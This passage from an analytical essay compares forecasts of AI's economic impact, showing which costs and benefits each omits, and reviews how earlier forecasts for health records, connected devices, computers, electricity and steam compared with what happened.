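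Respondents also forecast growth under a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do now, so the scenario partly reflects AI's price. The median economist forecast growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050 under this scenario, with an 80 percent range of 1 to 7 percent. Economists also expected 55 percent of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from about 62 percent, and attributed roughly half the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. If their answers are consistent, the growth forecast is already net of what those people would have produced.

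Many of the reasons the economists gave in their written explanations were costs or delays. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, mentions slow adoption, scarce chips and energy, and the years it takes to build power plants. Some economists also argued that moving money from labour into computing would not raise GDP until productivity improved. This overlooks that building data centres adds to GDP straight away.

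| Forecast | Horizon | Quantity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, 2017 (superseded) | 2030 | World GDP | Up to 14% higher |
| McKinsey, 2023 (dated) | 2040 | Labour productivity growth | +0.1 to 0.6 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 (superseded) | Ten years after wide adoption | US labour productivity growth | +1.5 points a year |
| Goldman Sachs, revised | 2034 | US GDP growth | +0.4 points in 2034 |
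| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 2035 and 2075 | US TFP and GDP | 1.5% and 3.7% higher |
| OECD, 2025 | Ten years | Labour productivity growth, US and UK | +0.4 to 1.3 points a year |
| IMF, 2025 | Five years | Productivity in Europe | About 1% higher |
| CBO, 2026 | 2036 | US output | 1% higher |
| Survey by Karger and colleagues, 2026 | 2030 and 2050 | Total US GDP growth | 2.5% a year (economists) |

### Which costs the forecasters subtract

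The next table also includes the forecasts described in earlier sections. It omits PwC, McKinsey, the OECD and CBO because their headline results don't show which of these costs they subtract. "No" means the calculation leaves out the cost, usually without comment. "By choice" means the forecaster openly assumes the cost away. "Implied" means people were forecasting GDP itself, which the cost would lower. The power bill is part of the price of AI, so the last column covers other energy costs, such as new grid lines and damage from emissions.

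| Forecast | Price of AI | Adjustment | Complementary investment | Depreciation | Displacement | Other energy costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 and revised | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Penn Wharton | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| IMF for Europe | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Acemoglu | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Aghion and Bunel, task formula | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
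| Korinek and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Partly | No |
| GATE | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | By choice | No |
| Survey by Karger and colleagues | Implied | Implied | Implied | No | Implied | Implied |

The task-based forecasts count as "partly" for adjustment because the trials they rely on include some of the time workers spent learning the tools. Korinek and colleagues' entry for complementary investment is unclear because they call their productivity gains "all-in" without separating out this cost. Their model and GATE both include depreciation, but the growth figures people quote from them don't subtract it. GATE's planner also pays for chips and research out of each year's output.

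Omissions are therefore common. None of the eight forecasts subtracts depreciation from its headline result, and only the survey's respondents had a clear reason to consider complementary investment. But four of the eight use the same formula, and most of the savings in it come from the same few trials. The formula has no term for most of these costs, so the omissions in those four forecasts do not reflect four separate decisions to ignore them.

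### Omitted benefits

Forecasts are biased towards optimism only if the costs they omit exceed the benefits they omit, and the omitted benefits are substantial. None of the forecasts in the table counts the value people get from using free chatbots at home. Arnon leaves out new products and faster research, and Aghion and Bunel also leave out faster research. Goldman's economists exclude physical work, which robots may eventually do. Acemoglu assumes that the share of tasks that AI could profitably do stays fixed for a decade, although AI is likely to get cheaper over that time.

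Some of these benefits can be compared with the costs. Suppose a quarter of the gain goes to paying for AI, at a price that covers the vendors' chips and electricity. The extra half-point of unemployment that Goldman projects would lower output by about 0.3 percent if labour earns 60 percent of GDP. A gain a tenth as large might bring a tenth as much unemployment. Among the benefits, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues estimate from surveys that people's use of chatbots is worth about 0.6 percent of US GDP.

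| Percent of GDP | Penn Wharton, 2035 | Goldman Sachs, full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Published gain | 1.5 | 15 |
| Price of AI | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Output lost to extra unemployment | Less than −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Consumers' benefit outside GDP, at its 2026 level | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Result | 1.7 | 11.5 |

On these assumptions, the Penn Wharton forecast slightly understates AI's total benefit and the larger Goldman forecast greatly overstates it, because the costs grow with the gain while the benefit to consumers starts from the same level in both cases. Costs would have to equal 40 percent of the Penn Wharton gain to cancel the consumer benefit. With Goldman's gain, the consumer benefit would have to reach about seven times its 2026 level to cancel the costs.

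The comparison is incomplete. Chatbots will probably be worth more to consumers in a world where AI adds 15 percent to output, and some of the 0.6 percent overlaps with gains at work. The table also leaves out reorganisation, complementary investment, lasting pay losses and emissions damage. With those included, the smaller forecast might also be too high.

Faster research could outweigh all of these in the long run. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek include it in a 2023 forecast, which Cunningham also summarises. They suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that these workers account for 60 percent of the economy, so output rises by 18 percent over ten years. They then add one percentage point a year to productivity growth because those workers also innovate faster. After twenty years, the extra point has raised output by a further 22 percent,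 more than the direct gain. But the one point is an assumption, and Korinek's later scenarios with other co-authors include almost no such effect by 2030.

Forecasters regularly leave out the same costs, but they also regularly leave out benefits, so their omissions are systematic without consistently pushing forecasts in one direction. A ten-year forecast of 1 or 2 percent could be too high or too low. A forecast of 10 percent or more that subtracts nothing for the AI itself is more likely to be too high, unless it also leaves out a large effect on research.

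Forecasters also disagree about more than costs. Cunningham argues that they differ mainly over how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy, a question that includes how quickly firms could adopt it and what would hold them back. If forecasters stated their assumptions about costs, part of that disagreement would be easier to examine.

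### Forecasters with something to sell

AI companies gain from high expectations, consultancies sell advice on using AI, and banks earn fees when clients invest in it. The table does not suggest that these interests led forecasters to hide costs, since university economists do not consistently subtract more. Korinek and colleagues wrote for the Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, and they account for unemployment and depreciation more fully than Acemoglu or Arnon do. Goldman subtracts less for the price of AI than the university forecasters, but slightly more for displacement.

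Commercial interest may influence which figure a forecaster puts first. PwC's "up to" figures are the top of a range, and Goldman's 7 percent depends on wide adoption. The academic forecasts lead with a central estimate, except that Acemoglu leads with an upper limit and then argues that the true figure is lower.

Tom's Guide reports that Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, sees no measurable contribution from AI to US productivity or GDP so far. The bank's *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) estimates that AI currently adds a net of only about 0.1 percentage points to US growth.

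In the survey, the median AI specialist and the median economist forecast the same growth for 2030. For 2050, the median specialist forecast 3.0 percent a year and the median economist 2.5 percent, or 5.3 and 3.5 percent under the rapid scenario. About half of the specialists worked at policy institutes rather than AI companies, so commercial interest alone can't explain the difference. People may also join AI companies because they already expect a great deal from the technology. Karger and colleagues found that opinions varied much more within each group than between the groups.

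### Wrong forecasts and misread ones

A missing cost makes a forecast wrong only if the cost affects what the forecast claims to predict. Purchased inputs, reorganisation and unemployment all lower measured GDP, so a GDP forecast that ignores them will be too high unless it also leaves out gains that offset them. Calling the forecast gross does not correct the error, because measured GDP will still be lower than predicted.

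A GDP forecast can match the official figure exactly even if it leaves out depreciation, the distress of losing a job or future damage from emissions. Readers make a mistake, however, if they treat the rise in GDP as a rise in income or living standards. This mistake is easy to make with the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, because its gain in NDP is smaller than its headline gain in GDP.

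Goldman's 7 and 15 percent are estimates of what AI could add to GDP if firms adopt it widely, find the capital and rehire the people they displace. If those conditions fail, GDP will rise by less, but that won't prove the estimates wrong, so they are hard to test. The bank's actual forecast, roughly 2 percent by 2034 if the addition grows evenly, is the one to compare with later statistics.

In 2024, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, used a conditional figure of this kind as if it were a forecast. Cunningham records that, to simulate AI's effect on output and inflation, they assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year for a decade, citing Goldman's 2023 paper and the estimate by Baily and his co-authors. In their model, this made GDP almost 30 percent higher after ten years. By then, Goldman had included only 0.4 points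 for AI in its own forecast of US growth for 2034.

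## How earlier technology forecasts compared with what happened

Current AI forecasts mostly concern future years, but some forecasts of earlier technologies are old enough to check. In two cases, electronic health records and internet-connected devices, the organisation that published the forecast later reviewed it and gave its own explanation of what went wrong.

### Electronic health records

In 2005, most American doctors still kept patients' records on paper. That year, Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues estimated in *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* that switching to computers could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They worked at RAND, which later simulated AI's effect on growth. Their model ran from 2004 to 2018, when 90 percent of hospitals and doctors would have the new systems. In 2018, shorter hospital stays would save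 $34.7 billion, and savings in nurses' time would add $13.7 billion. Lower spending on drugs, tests and paper files would bring the efficiency savings to $77.4 billion, and fewer medication errors would save roughly $4.5 billion more.

Hillestad and colleagues estimated the costs separately. They assumed that a doctor's office would lose 15 percent of its output for three months while staff learned the system, and would then spend a fifth of the initial cost on maintenance every year. For hospitals, they included both equipment and downtime. Their estimate came to $115 billion over fifteen years, or 18 percent of the $628 billion in efficiency savings.

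The $81 billion is a gross figure, before subtracting these costs. Hillestad's slides in *Can Information Technology Transform Health Care?* (2005) put the costs at about $10 billion a year. Nextgov's *Rand pegs health IT savings at $81B a year* (2005) and the Congressional Budget Office's *Evidence on the Costs and Benefits of Health Information Technology* (2008) both reported the $81 billion as net savings, which overstated the gain by about $10 billion a year.

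The Congressional Budget Office objected mainly that the researchers had estimated potential savings rather than likely ones. The researchers had acknowledged this, defining "potential" savings as those possible if doctors used compatible systems widely and well, with "appropriate changes in health care". But most American doctors charged for each service, so a doctor who used the computer to avoid a duplicate test lost the fee for it, while the insurer kept the saving. A system could therefore be worth its cost to the country and still be a bad purchase for the doctor.

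The choice of evidence also raised the estimate. When a published study found that computer records had saved nothing, Hillestad and colleagues attributed the result to poor or unfinished implementation and excluded it. If six hospitals in ten save 5 percent and the rest save nothing, the average saving is 3 percent, but a forecast based only on the successes will be 5 percent.

Some of the savings were also gross rather than net. Shorter hospital stays were the largest item, at 45 percent of the efficiency savings. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that doing the same procedures sooner moves part of their cost to earlier days without removing it, and that hospitals often shorten stays by sending patients to nursing facilities, which then bear the cost. In small practices, which employed about half of all doctors, the person who fetched the paper files usually also handled appointments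 and billing, so the practice could save some of that person's time but could not cut the job.

RAND's researchers stood by their work and objected in a reply, *Some Concerns About the CBO Study on Evidence of HIT Costs*, that the budget office had not quantified the benefits to patients' health and safety. In a 2008 Wall Street Journal article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, Hillestad said the projections might be conservative because they left out gains such as more efficient billing.

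The two sides also used different baselines. RAND compared future adoption with the level in 2004. The budget office's director explained in *The RAND health IT study redux* (2008) that adoption would keep growing under existing law, so a new law should be credited only with the adoption it added. For example, if adoption would have risen from 20 to 60 percent anyway, a law that lifted it to 90 percent would account for 30 of the 70 percentage points, or about $35 billion of the $81 billion. This is a fair objection to using the $81 billion figure in a debate about legislation, but it doesn't undermine RAND's estimate of what the technology itself was worth.

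RAND published its own review, by Kellermann and Jones, in 2013. According to their slides, *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises* (2013), 40 percent of doctors and 27 percent of hospitals had at least a basic system by then. Rival vendors' systems could not exchange records, doctors found them hard to use, and most providers had not reorganised their work. Quality and efficiency were "only marginally better (if that)".

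RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information Technology* (2013) also mentions that annual health spending had grown by $800 billion, but this is weak evidence of failure. In the tenth year of the 2005 model, which was 2013, efficiency savings were supposed to reach $59 billion, or about 2 percent of the $2.8 trillion that Americans spent on health care. Other changes in spending could easily hide a saving of that size. A later paper, the National Academy of Medicine's *Information Technology Interoperability and Use for Better Care and Evidence*, has better evidence. It finds that many detailed studies show how health information systems can help, but none shows a favourable effect across the whole industry.

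Kellermann and Jones blame the design and use of the systems and explicitly say their colleagues' analysis was not at fault. They expect the benefits to arrive once the 2005 conditions are met. This defence is too generous, because it means no disappointing result could ever count against the forecast. The excluded studies had probably reflected the same problem of poor implementation.

RAND's forecast was wrong mainly because the savings did not appear on schedule. Omitted costs explain little of the error. If the systems had cost twice as much as RAND assumed, the model would still have shown net savings of almost $400 billion.

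### Connected devices

The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, forecast in 2015 that the Internet of Things would create between $3.9 trillion and $11.1 trillion of value worldwide in 2025. The term covers sensors and controls that connect physical things to computers, from factory machines to fitness trackers. In *The Internet of Things*, Chui, Collins and Patel (2021) cut McKinsey's range for 2025 to between $2.8 trillion and $6.3 trillion.

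The forecast multiplies three quantities for each of more than a hundred uses: the share of possible users who adopt it, the effect on each user's costs or revenue, and the size of the activity. The result includes benefits that consumers don't pay for, so it is not a forecast of GDP. Chui and colleagues state that they did not adjust it for profitability or risk, and they describe no step that subtracts the cost of buying and installing the devices, so it is best read as a gross figure.

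| Value in 2025, $ trillion | 2015 forecast | 2021 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Factories (including hospitals and farms) | 1.20–3.70 | 0.69–1.75 |
| Human health | 0.17–1.59 | 0.35–0.78 |
| Vehicles | 0.21–0.74 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Homes | 0.20–0.35 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Offices | 0.06–0.14 | 0.09–0.23 |
| All nine settings | 3.9–11.1 | 2.8–6.3 |

Factories account for the largest part of the cut. About 70 percent of manufacturers had tried connected devices but never got past the pilot stage. The original forecast was too low for homes, where people could decide on their own to buy a robot vacuum cleaner. The share of households in rich countries with devices that automate chores rose from 3 to 10 percent.

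Excluding changes in the wider economy, Chui and colleagues attribute three quarters of the fall in the upper figure to slower adoption and a quarter to smaller effects per user. They consider the technology good enough for most uses and generally do not blame it for the fall. They say that companies treated the devices as an IT project when they needed to change how they worked, and that products from different makers did not work together.

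The size of the forecast's error is harder to judge because nobody measured the outcome directly. The 2015 work implied a range of $1.1 trillion to $3.6 trillion for 2020. Chui and colleagues put the value that users had actually obtained at $1.6 trillion, but elsewhere in the same document they give $1.3 trillion, and their table by setting has a range of $0.74 trillion to $1.6 trillion. All of these figures come from experts' judgements of adoption and impact. The result was either near the bottom of the original range or below it.

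The update also added a 2030 forecast of $5.5 trillion to $12.6 trillion. Axios' *Internet of Things projected to generate up to $12.6 trillion by 2030* (2021) put the top of that range in its headline and the downward revision further down, so a reader who saw only the 2015 and 2021 headlines would have thought that McKinsey had become more optimistic. If value grows at a steady rate between the two new forecasts, it reaches the old lower figure in 2027 and the old upper figure in 2029, so McKinsey in effect postponed its forecast by two and a half to four years.

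### When a missing cost looks like slow adoption

Slow adoption and omitted costs are related explanations, because firms adopt a system slowly when it costs more than the forecaster assumed. Suppose a sensor system would save each of 100 factories $1 million a year, and a forecaster expects all of them to install it. In 40 modern factories, it costs $0.5 million a year to run. In the other 60, engineers would have to connect it to old machines, which raises the cost to $1.2 million a year, so the owners don't install it.

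The forecast was $100 million, and the actual gross gain is $40 million. The owners of the other 60 factories were right not to adopt the technology, because the net gain is $20 million with 40 factories and would be only $8 million with all 100. A reviewer who compares only the forecast and the gross gain will attribute the $60 million shortfall to slow adoption.

Something like this probably happened with connected devices. Chui and colleagues report that 80 to 90 percent of installations take place in existing buildings and plants, and that almost every large one needs custom work. They list installation among the biggest costs. Subtracting an average cost at the end would not have fixed the forecast. In the example, taking $0.5 million off each factory's saving still gives $50 million, more than twice the true net gain. The forecaster has to include the cost earlier, when estimating who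 will adopt. Acemoglu's formula for AI does this by counting only the profitable share of tasks. That is an advantage over McKinsey's method, although his figure of 23 percent for that share rests on thin evidence.

The health records forecast is different because RAND did count the cost of the systems. Its researchers knew that most of the savings would go to insurers, so they called for government action. Their total still assumed that somebody would solve this problem.

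### Doubts about computers

Forecasters can also underestimate a technology because its early effects are small. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. This was an observation, not a forecast, but anyone who took it to mean that computers would never matter was soon proved wrong. A 1995 forecast that US labour productivity would keep growing by 1.4 percent a year, rather than the 2.2 percent of the computer boom, would have underestimated output per hour by about 10 percent after twelve years.

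One example is the forecast of 1 percent a year that Kiley criticised in 1999. The boom of the next few years easily exceeded it.

Projecting recent growth then produced the opposite error. From 2007 to 2019, productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year. A forecaster who had expected the boom's 2.2 percent growth to continue would have overestimated productivity in 2019 by nearly 9 percent, although the comparison is rough because the two growth rates come from different series.

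The economic historian Nicholas Crafts thinks the early disappointment was a mistake. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argues that computers and communications equipment were already adding a good deal to growth before 1995. His later work puts the contribution at 0.68 percentage points a year in 1974–1990. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of that reflects the American practice of adjusting computer prices for quality, which has no equivalent in his older data, but the remainder is still large. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, concludes that "perhaps the true paradox is that so much was expected of ICT" (information and communications technology).

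His 0.68 points are a gross figure, before adjustment costs are subtracted. Kiley subtracted them and found that computers slowed growth from 1985 to 1998. Both could be right, because computers may have been useful while installing them used up the benefit.

### Electricity and steam

Electricity took much longer to change factories. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and electric motors were driving factory machinery within about two years. In 1900, they still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. The old factories ran on one large steam engine, which turned a steel shaft running the length of the building. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with one big electric motor. They gained more when they gave machines their own motors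 and rearranged the building around the work. The economic historian Paul David made this argument well known in 1990 by comparing the dynamo with the computer.

When the gains came, they were very large. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, find that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. At those rates, productivity rose more in the last ten years than in the thirty before. An earlier version of the paper, from 1999, adds that the electric factory needed less fixed capital as well as less labour. A forecaster who counted the cost of rebuilding factories should also have counted a later saving on buildings and equipment.

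Steam was slower still, because the early engines burned too much coal. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but Crafts finds that steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the capital stock. For work that took a pre-Watt engine 30 pounds of coal, Watt's engine needed 12.5, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. Until high pressure became practical, a mill beside a good river had little reason to switch to steam. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, dates the peak effect on growth to about a hundred years after Watt's invention, whereas the working paper gives about eighty. Even at its peak, steam added less to annual growth than computers did in 1974–1990.

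The two delays had different causes. Factory owners had a usable electric motor decades before they had factories suited to it, while mill owners were waiting for a better steam engine. Neither case shows that people misjudged what the technology could eventually do, but a forecast that misses a long delay overstates what the gains are worth. If the discount rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate, a permanent gain that arrives forty years late loses about 70 percent of its present value.

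### Railways and the next best alternative

How much a technology adds depends on what people would have used without it. Economic historians measure this with the social saving, a method that became popular after Robert Fogel's 1964 study of American railways. Crafts defines it as how many more resources the old technology would need than the new one to supply the same quantity.

Suppose railways carry a million tons of grain at $1.00 a ton, and canal boats could carry it for $1.50. The railways' social saving is only $500,000, even though they carry all the grain and may look indispensable. If canals are slower or freeze in winter, the canal price should also include the cost of waiting.

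This calculation is net because it subtracts both what the railway uses up and what canals would have achieved. It leaves out the losses from changing over, such as the time boatmen spent looking for other work. It also overstates the benefit slightly, because at $1.50 a ton people would have shipped less grain. If they would have shipped 800,000 tons, the gain is nearer $450,000.

Crafts applies the method to steam engines. A horsepower cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910, in 1900 prices. British industry used about 9.7 million horsepower in 1910, so the improvement saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. British railways had a more noticeable effect in the middle of the century, when investors built the main lines quickly. By 1855, the railways' capital was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP, but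 the industry was still too small to transform the whole economy's growth.

A social saving estimate can also be too low if cheaper power or transport changes how the rest of the economy works. Crafts thinks such side effects were negligible before 1850. They may have mattered much more later in the century, as better engines helped factories cluster in cities and steamships let countries specialise.

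For AI, the equivalent of the canal is ordinary software. If an AI system saves an insurer $100,000 a year compared with paper forms, but a conventional program would have saved $60,000, AI's contribution is $40,000 before subtracting its extra cost. The trials behind the task-based forecasts compare AI with the tools workers already had, which is the right comparison for the year of the trial. A forecast for 2035 also requires a guess about how good the other tools would have become by then.

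### Famous misses are not a sample

These cases can't show how often technology forecasts fail or by how much. According to Kellermann and Jones, Hillestad and his colleagues' paper became one of its journal's best-read articles and influenced federal policy. That is why reviewers went back to check it. A forecast that turned out about right, or that nobody acted on, seldom gets a review eight years later. When the original publisher does the review, the reviewers also have some reason to blame events rather than the forecast. RAND's review openly blamed events, and McKinsey advises clients on connected devices.

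Economic history is biased towards technologies that eventually succeeded. Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they did, so their early sceptics now look impatient. Technologies that disappointed at first and kept disappointing get less attention. Anyone who argues that AI's gains will arrive late, as electricity's did, is already assuming that AI will be one of the successes.

A fair test would take every technology forecast published in some past year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and score them all. To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a quantity that somebody measures, and conditions that an outsider can check. RAND's forecast had a date and a quantity but made the result depend on "appropriate changes". McKinsey's had a date, but the top of its range was almost three times the bottom, and no statistical office collects the quantity it forecast. The AI forecasts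 stated as a change in GDP are better in that GDP is measured, but nobody can observe what GDP would have been without AI, which is the baseline for the change.

### What is different about AI

The most obvious difference is that AI has spread faster. In 2006, 12 percent of doctors had a comprehensive electronic record system, although hospitals had been able to buy one for decades. About three years after the release of ChatGPT, 69 percent of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed were using AI. People already had the computers and connections they needed, so adopting AI didn't require rewiring buildings.

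The comparison makes AI look better than it should, however, because the surveys count different things. Chui and colleagues counted only users who had deployed a device at full scale and left out pilots. By that standard, AI adoption would be well below 69 percent, since most firms have bought subscriptions and changed little else. RAND's figures for 2004 overstated adoption because they included hospitals that had signed a contract but installed nothing. The forecasts depend on how quickly firms reorganise, and AI's record on that is much less impressive.

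AI is also improving far faster than earlier technologies did. The real cost of steam power fell by about 1.7 percent a year between 1870 and 1910, while Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability has recently fallen by 71 percent a year. A delay like steam's, in which users waited decades for a machine worth buying, therefore looks unlikely for office work, though a delay like electricity's is easier to imagine.

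Some of the obstacles that held back electronic health records will matter less for AI. A firm that buys AI usually keeps what it saves, unlike a doctor whose savings go to an insurer. American medicine is still an exception, as are law firms that bill by the hour, which lose income when AI shortens a job.

Incompatible systems could be a bigger problem for AI than the adoption figures suggest. A chatbot that drafts letters needs no access to other systems, but an agent that settles insurance claims has to read and change records in several. Chui and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the value in their low scenario for 2030 depended on devices working together, compared with 74 percent in their high scenario. The larger AI forecasts probably also depend more on compatible systems, because they assume that AI takes over whole processes and not only single tasks.

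The historical pattern of shortening delays is a weak basis for predicting how soon AI will have its main effect. Steam took 80 to 100 years and electricity about 40, and Crafts considers the effect of computers quite fast by comparison. If the trend continued, AI might need only a decade or so. But the trend rests on three technologies that historians picked because they worked, and the delays had different causes.

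Like RAND, the AI forecasters build a national total from a few studies in which the technology worked. The task-based formula leaves out the factory losses that McElheran and colleagues found. There are reasons for this, since those losses concern older kinds of AI in a different setting, but RAND's researchers also had a reason for leaving out the hospitals that saved nothing.
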